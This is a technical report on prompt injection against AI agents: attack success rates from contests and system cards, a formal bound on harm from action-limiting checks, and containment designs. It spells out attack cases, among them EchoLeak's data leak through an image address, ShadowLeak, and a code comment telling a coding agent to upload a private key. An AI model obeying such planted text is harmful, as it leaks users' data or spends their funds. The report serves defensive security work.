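Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences with attacks that kept adapting to each defence. The attacks bypassed all 12, most of them with success rates above 90%. The attack methods were gradient descent, which uses a model's internals to work out which changes to a text would help the attack; reinforcement learning, which trains an attacking model on its own successes; random search; and human red-teaming, in which people attack a system to test it.

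The original papers weren't necessarily careless, because a defence can stop every attack its developers collected and still have a weakness to similar attacks that only someone looking for it will find. The experiments are less informative about the models of late 2026, because most of the defences were research prototypes on models that are now old, and some of the attacks needed access to a model's internals, which outsiders don't have with commercial models.

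Since then, the largest public test has been a contest that Gray Swan designed with the AI security institutes of the UK and US governments and with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It tested whether attackers could hijack an agent without the user noticing. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed the results, and Dziemian (2026) summarises them in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*. The 464 participants made over 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models and succeeded against every model at least once. The attacks were adaptive in the ordinary sense, since participants saw what failed and tried something else. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute, values such contests because participants develop new attacks on current models and defences.

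The participants had far more attempts than most real attackers would make against one victim, but an attacker can make hundreds of attempts in private, perhaps on a different model, and send the victim only the version that worked. In an earlier Gray Swan contest, people broke every one of about 50 agents, at a rate of one rule violation every 25 chats. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that between 15% and 50% of the attacks also worked on other models.

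Developers now also report how attackers' success rate grows with the number of attempts. VentureBeat gives Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the agent operated a graphical interface by looking at the screen and clicking, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure only to 57.1%.

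In tests with adaptive attackers, Claude Haiku 5.5, a newer and cheaper model, largely matched Anthropic's frontier models, but it did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark. Most of its remaining vulnerability on that benchmark was in graphical computer use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). One possible reason is that a screenshot combines trusted and untrusted text in a single image, so spotlighting has no separate untrusted text to mark.

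### The newest results

Most of the figures developers now publish come from testing models on attacks collected in Gray Swan's contests. They give the estimated chance that at least one attack succeeds within a certain number of attempts, averaged over the scenarios. OpenAI tested Astra on 1,810 attacks from contests up to April 2026, months before the model's release. People wrote these attacks to beat frontier models, so they are much stronger than most of what the web scans found. But the collection is fixed, so a rate "within 15 attempts" covers only 15 tries with ready-made attacks, and an attacker who studied Astra's replies between tries might do better.

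The table's figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from Anthropic's July 2026 system card, as quoted in Schneier's (2026) *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The last three rows come from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which Gray Swan launched in December 2026 and says it funds independently. iAfrica reports two of these rows, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the third.

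| Model | Gray Swan attacks used in | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | An older benchmark | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's card for Opus 5 | 1 / 15 | 0.5% / 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's card for Opus 5 | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic's card for Opus 5 | 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's card for Astra | 15 | 27.0% |
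| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's card for Astra | 15 | 8.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | The tracker | 15 | 2.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | The tracker | 15 | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | The tracker | 15 | 94.3% |

The two companies' cards report different rates for the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol (20.0% in one and 27.0% in the other), so Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% don't establish that Opus 5 is four times safer. Comparisons within a single card are more reliable, and they show that both companies cut the rate by about two thirds from one model to the next.

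This report has no such figure for Claude Opus 5.5, which followed Opus 5 in September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls it more resistant than Opus 5, and its *System Card* (2026) reports that it matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test. The card also warns that, in at least some circumstances, Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. iAfrica places Anthropic's models close behind Google's in the tracker.

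More attempts help the attacker, but less than they would if each attempt were independent. At a 4.7% success rate per attempt, at least one of 100 independent attempts on Opus 4.5 would succeed 99% of the time, but the measured figure was 63%. The model apparently resists almost every attack in the collection in some scenarios and fails quickly in others, so the average across scenarios greatly understates its weakness in a few of them.

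How the models rank also depends on the test. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* covers 15 commercial models that Cisco attacked directly, as a hostile user would, first with single messages and then in longer conversations. In conversations, the success rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% against GPT-5.4 and from 3.6% to 16.2% against Claude Opus 4.6, so GPT-5.4 went from the more resistant of the two to the less resistant. Against Amazon's Nova Micro, the rate fell from 64.9% to 30.9%. Cisco didn't plant text in documents, so these rates don't carry over to indirect injection.

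Tests on short tasks may also make models look more resistant than they are. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* is a benchmark of long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, with attacks modelled on real cases. PromptArmor, which sells protection against such attacks, claims that they succeed more often against frontier models in its benchmark than in any other. It also claims that no other benchmark records a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon, but Gray Swan's tracker lists a 2.5% attack success rate for that model.

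No attacks succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios when it ran with the complete product's safeguards, which scan incoming text and block some actions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* takes its headline from this result. Without those safeguards, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time. That is still a large improvement over the roughly 31% that VentureBeat reports for Opus 4.8 before safeguards, if the two figures measure the same thing.

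Zero successes in 129 independent trials would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Even that limit holds only if future attacks resemble those tested.

### Whether resistance can be the main defence

Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who finds Opus 5's resistance to prompt injection more exciting than its other scores and calls the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully". OpenAI similarly regards a model's own alignment as the main way to prevent misbehaviour in general, with monitoring as an additional layer.

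There are good reasons to make resistance the main defence against injection too. A resistant model assesses every action, including those that no rule covers. It can follow the harmless part of a stranger's setup guide and leave out the rest, which a fixed rule can't easily do. Measured resistance has improved quickly, and the injections that researchers have found on the open web are mostly crude. If the usual attacker is a prankster copying a well-known injection, a model that resists most of Gray Swan's collection will rarely fall for it. Like a spam filter, resistance doesn't have to be perfect to be useful.

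One objection to attack success rates is that they average over a particular set of attacks, and an attacker doesn't have to send an average one. If a rate of 0.2% means that one attack in 500 works every time, the attacker only has to find that attack once. Every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so the same email could then work on many users until the developer notices and retrains the model.

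Even if every attack had the same 0.2% chance, a message that reached a million agents would succeed about 2,000 times. An attacker can therefore spread retries over many victims without any of them seeing more than one. This risk is in addition to the one calculated in the previous section, which builds up when one agent rereads an injection.

Spam is also a poor comparison for some agents. A message that gets past a spam filter wastes a few seconds of the reader's time, but an injection that gets past a model can make the agent do anything it has permission to do. A 2% success rate for injections may be fine for an agent that summarises articles but terrible for one that can empty a bank account.

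The developers don't claim to have solved the problem. The Decoder reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, a position close to the NCSC's. PYMNTS describes an earlier adaptive attacker's 1% success rate against Anthropic's model as "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem". These statements are older than the best results in the table, and OpenAI or Anthropic might be more optimistic today. But Google, whose models lead the tracker, still puts fixed rules outside Gemini, and Anthropic needed scanning and blocked actions to reduce the attack success rate from 3.7% to zero.

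The optimists are probably right that more resistant models will have fewer incidents. Lowering the attack success rate from 5.5% to 2.0% should prevent many of them, and a company that chooses a model with a rate of 94.3% is taking a much larger risk than it has to. But the rate doesn't put an upper limit on the damage a successful attack can do. Opus 5's rate would be 2.0% whether the agent had permission to spend ten dollars or ten million.

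## The argument that limiting actions bounds harm

A cap on an agent's spending can limit the loss even when an injection fools the agent completely. Suppose an agent pays a company's bills by reading the mailbox that receives supplier invoices, working out whom to pay and how much, and calling a payment tool connected to an account that holds 200,000. If the tool accepts any payee and any amount, one successful injection can empty the account.

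The company could put a small program, called the check, between the agent and the bank. The check pays only suppliers on the company's register, refuses any payment above 5,000, and stops after three payments in a run. A run then costs the company at most 3 × 5,000 = 15,000, whatever the agent does.

| Rules in force | Most that one run can pay out |
|---|---|
| None | 200,000, in one payment |
| Registered suppliers only | 200,000, in one payment |
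| Registered suppliers, three payments | 200,000, in one payment |
| Registered suppliers, 5,000 per payment | 200,000, in 40 payments |
| Any payee, 5,000 per payment, three payments | 15,000 |
| All three rules | 15,000 |

The amount limit and the count limit each work only if the other is also in place. The supplier rule changes who can collect the money, though it doesn't lower any figure in the table. An outsider who plants their own account number gets nothing, so the attacker must be a registered supplier or take over a supplier's account. The table counts every payment as a loss, including one to an honest supplier who might well send it back.

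### Why the bound holds for any agent

The same reasoning works for any agent and any set of rules. It needs four definitions:

- The agent is any function that takes a context and returns a proposed action. It can be random, and the attacker may even have written it.
- *s* is the list of actions that the check has executed so far in the run.
- *P* is the permitted set, written here as a set of whole lists so that the rules can count payments and add up amounts. Trusted information fixes it, such as the company's rules and its supplier register. It includes the empty list.
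- *H(s)* is the harm that the list *s* does in the worst situation the attacker could arrange.

When the agent proposes an action, the check tests whether *s* with that action added to the end is in *P*. If it is, the check executes the action. Otherwise, it refuses the action and *s* stays the same.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. At the start *s* is empty, so it is in *P*. Suppose *s* is in *P* after some step and the agent proposes another action. The check executes the action only if the longer list is in *P*. If the check refuses, *s* hasn't changed and is still in *P*. So *s* is in *P* after every step, no matter how long the run lasts, and the harm *H(s)* can't exceed the harm bound *B*, the largest harm that any list in *P* can do. For the invoice agent, *P* contains every list of up to three payments of up to 5,000 to registered suppliers, and *B* is 15,000.

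The bound doesn't depend on the context, because the context can only affect what the agent proposes and the proof covers every possible proposal. The bound would be the same if the attacker wrote the tool calls instead of the model. The NCSC advises designers to plan for this case.

The chance of a successful injection doesn't appear in *B* either, because *B* limits the loss from a single run, however rarely such losses occur. Suppose an attack hijacks 2% of the runs it reaches and the other runs lose nothing. The expected loss per attacked run is then at most 2% of *B*, which is 4,000 for the unrestricted agent and 300 for the restricted one. A model ten times as resistant would cut those figures to 400 and 30, but a single hijacked run could still lose 200,000 or 15,000.

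Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, give essentially this induction for a check built around a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. They treat the model itself as the attacker and assume that it controls its own context, knows every rule and can plan over many steps. In their main example, an agent with privilege level 1 may transfer at most 500 a day, and changing that limit requires a level of at least 10. If the agent splits a large transfer into small ones, the check adds them up and blocks the one that would take the total past 500. If the agent tries to raise the limit first, the check blocks that too, so the agent can only go back to splitting transfers. A simpler check that looked at each transfer separately failed to stop this kind of splitting.

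Wu and colleagues offer Gödel's and Turing's theorems as a possible foundation for their approach, but the proof uses ordinary induction and needs neither theorem. It does require care with the solver, which checks whether an action is consistent with the rules. Being consistent with the rules is the same as obeying them only if every relevant quantity has a known value, as in the transfer example. If the amount were left open, the solver could find some amount that satisfies the rules and approve a transfer that breaks them.

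The proof comes down to the fact that a program which executes only permitted actions will execute only permitted actions, so it may look like a tautology. It is useful because it replaces the question of how likely the model is to obey with questions about the rules and the software. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) phrases these as "is the policy right, is the code right". Their answers don't depend on how likely the model is to obey, which can change whenever an attacker finds a better injection.

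Aljumaily and colleagues also simulated models that ranged from almost immune to almost always obedient. When a warning in the prompt was the only defence, the success rate of a single attack rose from 2.2% to 98.2% across that range. With their strictest check, it levelled off at 7.7%. They built the simulation so that the check doesn't depend on the model's susceptibility, so this result illustrates the proof but isn't independent evidence for it. But the strictest check also let through 7.7% of attacks in a test with a real model, the small open-weights Qwen2.5-7B, which proposed the attacker's action in 84% of attacked runs. All the successful attacks in that test came from one of the 13 tasks, in which the agent was allowed to write a report and wrote a false one.

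### Four premises

The proof takes for granted that the check sees everything and that the attacker can't change *P*. It also leaves open how large *B* is. The argument that limiting actions contains the harm therefore has four premises:

1. Every effect passes the check.
2. The check does not rely on text the attacker can write.
3. No single permitted action does more than an accepted harm.
4. No series of permitted actions does either.

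The first two premises make the bound true, and the last two determine whether it is small. An agent permitted to do anything can satisfy the first two, but its bound is the entire account. The fourth premise includes the third, since one action is a series of length one, but the two call for different rules. The third calls for a limit on each payment, and the fourth calls for a running count or total.

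The first premise fails if the invoice agent also has a browser that is logged in to the bank, because the agent can then pay without using the payment tool. *APEX* (2026), which proposes another check on agents' actions, limits its guarantee to operations that go through registered interfaces. The action that runs must also be the one that the check examined. Wu and colleagues have to assume that their model of the action includes all its side effects, because a permitted action could otherwise have an effect that was never checked.

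The second premise can hold even if the attacker writes the invoice from which the agent takes the payee and amount. The attacker is then only choosing among payments that the company has already permitted, and might get 4,900 sent to the wrong registered supplier. But the premise fails if the agent can add suppliers to the register after reading an email about a change of bank details, because the attacker can then add to *P* as well as choose from it. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing such rules, the attacker can influence which actions the agent proposes, their arguments and their order, but the agent can't change the rules or issue approvals. The premise failed for Progent in the compaction tests described earlier, because Progent took its list of permitted accounts from a summary that included the attacker's account.

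A check may also need facts about the world, such as how much the agent has already paid today. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a trusted program collects those facts, and the guarantee holds only if they match the real state of the environment. If a check took the total from the agent's own notes, it would rely on text that an attacker may have written.

The count limit holds only if the check counts correctly. If the bank's reply to a payment gets lost and the check counts only confirmed payments, the agent can pay again, and both payments may go through. *Agenra* avoids this by counting every approved attempt, even if its outcome is unknown, so a failed payment still uses up one of the three allowed payments. A different problem arises if the agent has already made two payments and proposes two more at the same moment. The check may count each as the third and approve both. The formal results in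 *Agenra* assume one call at a time. *Bounded Agents* (2026) requires the system to deduct from the budget before each action runs, in a single step that nothing can interrupt.

*Bounded Agents* also extends the bound to agents that hand work to other agents. Each agent in the chain gets no more permissions or remaining budget than the one above it. By induction down the chain, an attacker who takes over a helper can do no more than the helper's own permissions and budget allow. Helpers that work side by side have to share one budget. If the invoice agent instead gave each of four helpers its full allowance of 15,000, the company could lose 60,000 even though every helper stayed within its limit.

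*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on how systems decide what an agent may do. It identifies two main unsolved problems: enforcing the rules while the agent runs, and limiting the combined effect of many actions. Enforcement bears mostly on the first two premises, and the fourth premise is about combined effects.

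Even if all four premises hold, the bound covers only the harm that the company counted. The figure of 15,000 is for money paid out in one run, so 14 hijacked runs would still empty the account. It also leaves out late fees, which an attacker could cause by persuading the agent to pay nobody. The check couldn't prevent this, because it can refuse a payment but can't make the agent pay a bill. Since the empty list is always in *P*, a bound that counts all the harm can never be lower than the cost of paying nobody.

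### Where the idea comes from

The argument is much older than language models. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would write their own programs. Because a malicious user could run almost any program, the designers could assume little more about a program than the proof above assumes about an agent.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports an expert panel's proposal for a reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of authorised uses. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The requirement that the system always invokes it is the first premise. Protection from tampering is part of the second premise,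 though an attacker who can't alter the check may still be able to feed it false information. The size requirement is meant to let people verify that the other two hold.

Anderson shows how an operating system, Honeywell's GCOS III, failed this standard. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that protection switched off, so the system didn't always invoke the monitor. The operating system was also too large to count as the monitor itself, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely. A language model with billions of parameters would fail the size requirement by a much wider margin, which is a good reason not to use one as the check.

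Anderson also had doubts about tiger teams, the red teams of the time. A team that breaks in has found a flaw, but fixing it doesn't show that there are no others. If the team fails to break in, the system's security is unknown. Opus 5's security is likewise unknown after the 129 browser scenarios in which no attack on it succeeded.

Under the principle of least privilege, from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. In the terms used above, *P* should be as small as the work permits. Limits that are too tight interfere with the work. A company with an invoice of 12,000 to pay has to raise the 5,000 limit or have a person make that payment, and a limit of three payments will be a nuisance on a day with ten invoices.

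Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend listing what a program may do instead of what it may not, an idea they credit to E. Glaser. Leaving a supplier off a list of permitted suppliers blocks a genuine payment, and the supplier soon complains, whereas leaving an account off a list of banned accounts lets a payment through, perhaps without anyone noticing. *LEANGUARD* follows the same principle by refusing an action if no rule permits it or if evaluating the rules produces an error.

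They also warn against focusing on protection mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat, because this can create false confidence in the system as a whole. The induction above is such a mechanism. Designers may be tempted to spend a lot of effort proving that the check enforces its rules, and much less verifying that the supplier register is correct.

The third source, Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), recounts a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, which translated programs into a form the machine could run, had permission to write in its own directory to save usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could tell the compiler where to save debugging output, and one of them gave it the name of the billing file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the file because the compiler had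 permission to write in that directory.

The compiler is a deputy because it acts with authority that others gave it, and it is confused because that authority comes from two sources and it can't specify to the system which one it is using. Aljumaily and colleagues and Surapani and colleagues describe an injected agent as a confused deputy. The invoice agent has the company's authority over its account, but a stranger supplies the account number for the payment, and the bank pays because it sees only the company's credentials.

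Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that both identifies an object and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would get one ticket for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user who had no ticket for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it. Similarly, the invoice agent could get one ticket for each registered supplier instead of a tool that accepts any account number.

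Capabilities help a language model less than they helped the compiler. The compiler's programmers knew which capability went with which output and could write that into the code. A model chooses a capability after reading its context, so a forged invoice can still cause it to choose the wrong one. The model can pay only the suppliers its capabilities cover, but it can still confuse one of those suppliers with another.

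### Containment, prevention and detection

Prevention, which includes training and spotlighting, is meant to stop planted text from changing what the agent proposes. Detection, which includes classifiers, is meant to catch an attack so that a person or a program can respond. Containment, such as the check on the invoice agent, limits the harm when both have failed. According to *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), giving an agent narrower credentials reduces the damage an injection can do but doesn't stop it from steering the agent.

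The same rule can belong to either prevention or containment. A 5,000 payment limit in the developer's instructions attempts prevention, but an injection may cause the model to ignore it. The limit becomes containment when the payment tool rejects anything above 5,000. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes this point about the "blast radius", which is everything that one mistake or compromise can affect before someone has to give new permission. The blast radius depends on the agent's credentials, network connections and tools, and a warning in the prompt removes none of them.

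Some containment depends on detection. *Airlock* (2026) describes a system that responds to an alert by cutting off the affected agents' access to data or devices. This prevents harm only if the response arrives before the action takes effect. In one test, a faulty schedule led agents to send the wrong commands to lamps. Blocking the schedule at its source worked if the alert came early, but once other agents had read it, 13 commands per run still got through. A limit set in advance avoids this problem because the check refuses the fourth payment whether or not anyone has noticed an attack.

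Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, propose a stricter limit. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. In one example, an agent finds the month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. A separate model reads each file and can answer only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can then at most get itself forwarded, which its author could also achieve by sending a real invoice.

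That works because forwarding an invoice doesn't spend any money. An agent that pays invoices can't meet the same standard, because its job is to act on documents that outsiders write. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that their designs rule out some tasks, and doubt that a general-purpose agent built on today's kind of language model can offer reliable safety guarantees. A company that uses an agent to pay invoices has to accept some risk of harm and decide how much.

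Prevention is still useful alongside containment. When Aljumaily and colleagues added spotlighting and a classifier to their strictest check in the simulation, the harm from a fully compromised model stayed the same, but the success rate of a single ordinary attack fell from about 4% to 0.3%. The extra layers also made the agent fail about 4.5% more of its ordinary tasks.

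## What the check must cover and what it may rely on

The invoice agent's limit of 15,000 holds only if every effect goes through the check and the check doesn't rely on text the attacker can write. Both conditions are easy to break by accident, because agents have effects that nobody listed as tools, and many proposed checks read the same text that misled the agent.

### Routes around the check

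The first premise, which Saltzer and Schroeder call complete mediation, is that a system must check every access to every object for authority. They apply this to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. They also explain that gaps are hard to find because people doing ordinary work don't try improper routes, so a route around the check causes no trouble until somebody looks for one.

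A single route that the check doesn't cover is enough to bypass it. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a design for controlling agents with signed permits, tests this by deliberately giving the agent a second, direct route to a protected action. The action went ahead, although every permit mechanism on the normal route was working correctly.

Developers usually put the check at the point where the program around the model runs tool calls. This works well for a payment tool but badly for a shell, which can run any command. The check covers the command that starts a script, but the script can then open files and network connections without another tool call. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) lists the effects a check has to cover, which are those on files, shell commands, network requests, code repositories, stored memory, and software packages and build systems. Its guarantee does not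 apply to any route left outside the check. Some of these effects happen later or on another machine. Installing a package can run its bundled code, and a change to a build file may do nothing until the company's build server reads it.

The agent's own settings belong on the list too. To find out whether a user can read a file, Saltzer and Schroeder would also ask whether he can change the list of who may read it, and whether he can change who may change that list. If the invoice agent has a tool that can edit the file where the company stores the 5,000 limit, an injected agent could raise the limit to 200,000 and then make a single payment of that size, which would pass the check.

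Saltzer and Schroeder are also wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. If the company removes a supplier from its register at noon, a check that still uses the morning's copy will keep approving payments to that supplier.

### EchoLeak

An assistant with no tool for sending messages can still leak data through the way a browser displays its answers. This happened with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. The research group Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how it worked:

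1. An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions that seemed to be meant for the employee. Microsoft's injection classifier let it through.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material.
3. Following the email's instructions, Copilot put sensitive information into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's browser tried to load the image, which sent the address, and the information in it, out of the company.

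The employee didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft had Copilot remove outside links from its answers and let the page load images only from approved domains. But the link filter missed some ways of writing a link, and one approved domain hosted a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. The browser contacted only that approved domain, which passed the data on to the attacker. The safeguards checked the form of a link and the first domain it led to, but not what the request carried or where it ended up.

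Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before its publication in June. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports no evidence that anyone had exploited it outside research, and calls it the first known case of prompt injection extracting data from an AI product in real use. Willison (2025) says that a dozen products had already had the same kind of leak. One was Copilot itself. *Trust No AI* (2024) reports that it had a flaw in 2024 that needed the user to click a link. Amazon dealt with a similar problem in its assistant Q for Business by no longer displaying links. A less drastic fix would treat each displayed address as an outgoing message that must pass the check.

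*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research. A prepared email caused the agent to search the user's Gmail inbox and then visit an attacker's web address that included the data it had found. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the user's computer might not have detected it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no public evidence of victims. A check has to run where the effect starts, and the customer may not control that place if the agent is hosted.

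### Sandboxes and network limits

An operating-system sandbox restricts which files and other resources a program and anything it starts can use. A script the agent writes and runs is therefore under the same restrictions as the agent. A network limit likewise restricts their connections to approved addresses.

UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of teaching slides, gives the example of a user who asks a coding agent to review a stranger's code. A comment in the code tells the agent to upload the user's private key. A sandbox that limits the agent to the project's files keeps it from reading the key, and a network limit stops it from uploading the key to an unapproved address. Either alone would defeat this attack. A checkpoint, which saves files so that the user can restore them later, doesn't help here because restoring files can't undo the upload.

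*Stop Means Stop* (2026) uses network limits to support a separate check. Its proof assumes that every action waits for the check's permission, and the developer has to ensure this. A developer can place the check at the single point where the agent's framework runs tools, then scan the code for calls that bypass it. But the scan misses some calls, including those inside other companies' software. A stronger method is to have the operating system's kernel refuse every network connection except one to the check.

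Sandboxes and network limits can't replace the check, because they only restrict which files and network addresses the agent can reach. The invoice agent has to connect to the bank, and a rule that allows the connection allows a payment of 200,000 as well as one of 5. The company can instead let the agent connect only to the payment tool's check, which applies the company's limits on payments.

*Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) combines the two. It runs the agent in a small virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and puts a monitor outside it. All network traffic and all changes to the user's working files go through the monitor, which decrypts the traffic to inspect each request. This adds about two milliseconds per operation.

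The monitor can also hold an action until it has more evidence. In Hempel and colleagues' example, a setup guide tells the agent to install a hook, a script that runs automatically whenever someone saves a version of the code. Many legitimate projects use hooks, so the monitor can't refuse them all. It applies the change to a copy of the files and lets the agent continue. When the hook runs, it tries to send out a private key. The monitor refuses the request, and a separate model that judges the held actions then discards the hook.

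With GPT-4.1 as the agent, Kairos cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 47.0% to 2.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 85.1% of tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without it. These figures measure how well Kairos decides what to allow, but they don't test whether anything can bypass it. AgentDojo's tools are simulated and don't run in a virtual machine, so Hempel and colleagues attached the monitor to the tool calls instead. Kairos still assumes complete mediation. It takes for granted that the agent can't escape the virtual machine and that the model's provider isn't helping the attacker.

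Kairos also leaves out harm done by the text of the agent's reply. An EchoLeak-style leak happens in the program that displays the reply, so if that program runs outside the virtual machine, it needs its own check.

A refusal can reveal information. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an agent that learns from a refusal that a protected file exists and reports this in an email it is allowed to send.

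### What the check reads

Even a check that sees every effect is of limited use if outside text can change its decisions. Checks differ a lot in how much of that text they read:

| Kind of check | What it reads | When outside text can sway it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in the prompt | The whole context | Whenever the agent reads outside text |
| Fixed rule in ordinary software | The proposed action, the rules and trusted records | If outsiders can alter the rules or records |
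| Policy written by a model | Whatever the model read before writing it | If that included outside text |
| Model acting as judge | The task, the action and usually some of the history | Whenever any of these contains outside text |
| Human approval | Whatever the person sees | If that repeats the agent's account or a forged document |

The second row is the kind of check the proof in the previous section needs.

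### Rules in the prompt

A rule in the prompt, such as "never delete a release without verifying it first", isn't a check, because an injection can make the model ignore it. In a long run, the program around the model may also drop or rewrite the rule, so the model never sees it.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, studied this second problem. A rule can disappear when the program trims the history. It can survive in a weaker form, for example if a summary says to clean up releases "when appropriate". Or it can end up applying to the wrong thing, if "this repository" now refers to a different one. None of this requires an injection. A long log file can push a rule out of the history, and an attacker who controls only the length of a document can make this more likely.

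Santos-Grueiro took recorded histories from two agent frameworks, AutoGen on 90 customer-service tasks and OpenHands on five programming tasks. These gave 1,996 moments at which the agent was about to act. He replayed them with a rule stored either in a protected part of the context or as an early message in the ordinary history. He also varied how much other text competed for the space, expressed as a ratio, where 1 means the other text exactly fills the space available for it.

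| Where the rule was, and how the program shortened the history | Rule intact at ratio 0.5 | At 1 | At 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected part, both frameworks | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AutoGen history, limited number of messages | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| AutoGen history, keeping the start and end | 43% | 15% | 0% |
| AutoGen history, limited number of tokens | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenHands history, dropping older parts | 100% | 0% | 0% |
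| OpenHands history, summarising | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The replay was a stress test. In the original recordings, the ratio never rose above 0.113, so none of those agents was close to running out of space. The replay doesn't show how often deployed agents lose rules or how often developers leave important rules in the ordinary history.

In a separate test of five models, losing a rule also didn't make them break it. Santos-Grueiro recorded 90 runs with a harmful tool available. The rule was missing or damaged in 20 of those runs, but no model proposed a forbidden action in any of the 90. The tools' descriptions still hinted at what was allowed, which may have helped. Twenty runs is also a small sample. Even if they were independent, finding no violations in them is consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 14%.

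The safest fix for lost rules is to stop before calling the model if the rules don't all fit. In 48 deliberately tight cases, a program restored what it could of the relevant rules, but in 25 of them it called the model with some rules still missing. When the program first checked that all the rules would fit, it stopped in those 25 cases instead. Santos-Grueiro also recommends enforcing the rules in software when the agent acts.

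### Policies written by a model

A company can't write rules in advance for every request its employees might make. Some systems therefore have a model turn each request into a policy, which ordinary software then enforces. If a user asks the agent to pay 900 in rent to a particular account, the policy can permit that payment and no other.

A policy written by a model is safe from injection only if the model writes it before reading any untrusted text. Progent did not meet this condition when it worked from poisoned summaries. *Agenra* avoids the problem by checking the rules against the user's authenticated request and then installing them where tool results can't change them. Even so, the user may have pasted untrusted text into the request, and a model can write an overly loose policy even without an attacker.

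The condition also limits what the agent can do, because a policy written at the start can't include anything the agent finds out later. If the user just says "pay this bill", the agent learns the account number only when it reads the bill. AgentDyn has many tasks of this kind. In the results that Hempel and colleagues cite, an agent protected by Progent completed 5.8% of AgentDyn's tasks under attack, compared with 55.5% for an undefended agent. If the model updates the policy after reading the bill, whoever wrote the bill can influence what the policy allows. Looking the supplier up in the company's register would be safer.

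### A model as judge

Kairos uses a judge for the cases that its fixed rules leave open. The judge is a separate model with no tools that compares each held action with the user's task. It has to read some untrusted text to do this, so Hempel and colleagues expect attackers to target it. To limit the damage, they let the judge release only what the rules have left open and never let it override a refusal. The monitor also treats an unreadable answer from the judge as a refusal.

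The judge about doubled the number of AgentDojo tasks that the agent completed, while the attack success rate stayed about the same. Without the judge, the monitor refused everything that its rules left open, and the agent completed only 42.7% of the tasks.

The judge did worse against an adaptive attacker, who used a language model to rewrite each injection over six rounds. These attacks succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 52.4% without a defence. The successful ones targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, because the judge treated this instruction as permission for whatever the document said. Hempel and colleagues regard 8.8% as a minimum, since the attacker could see only whether each attempt had worked.

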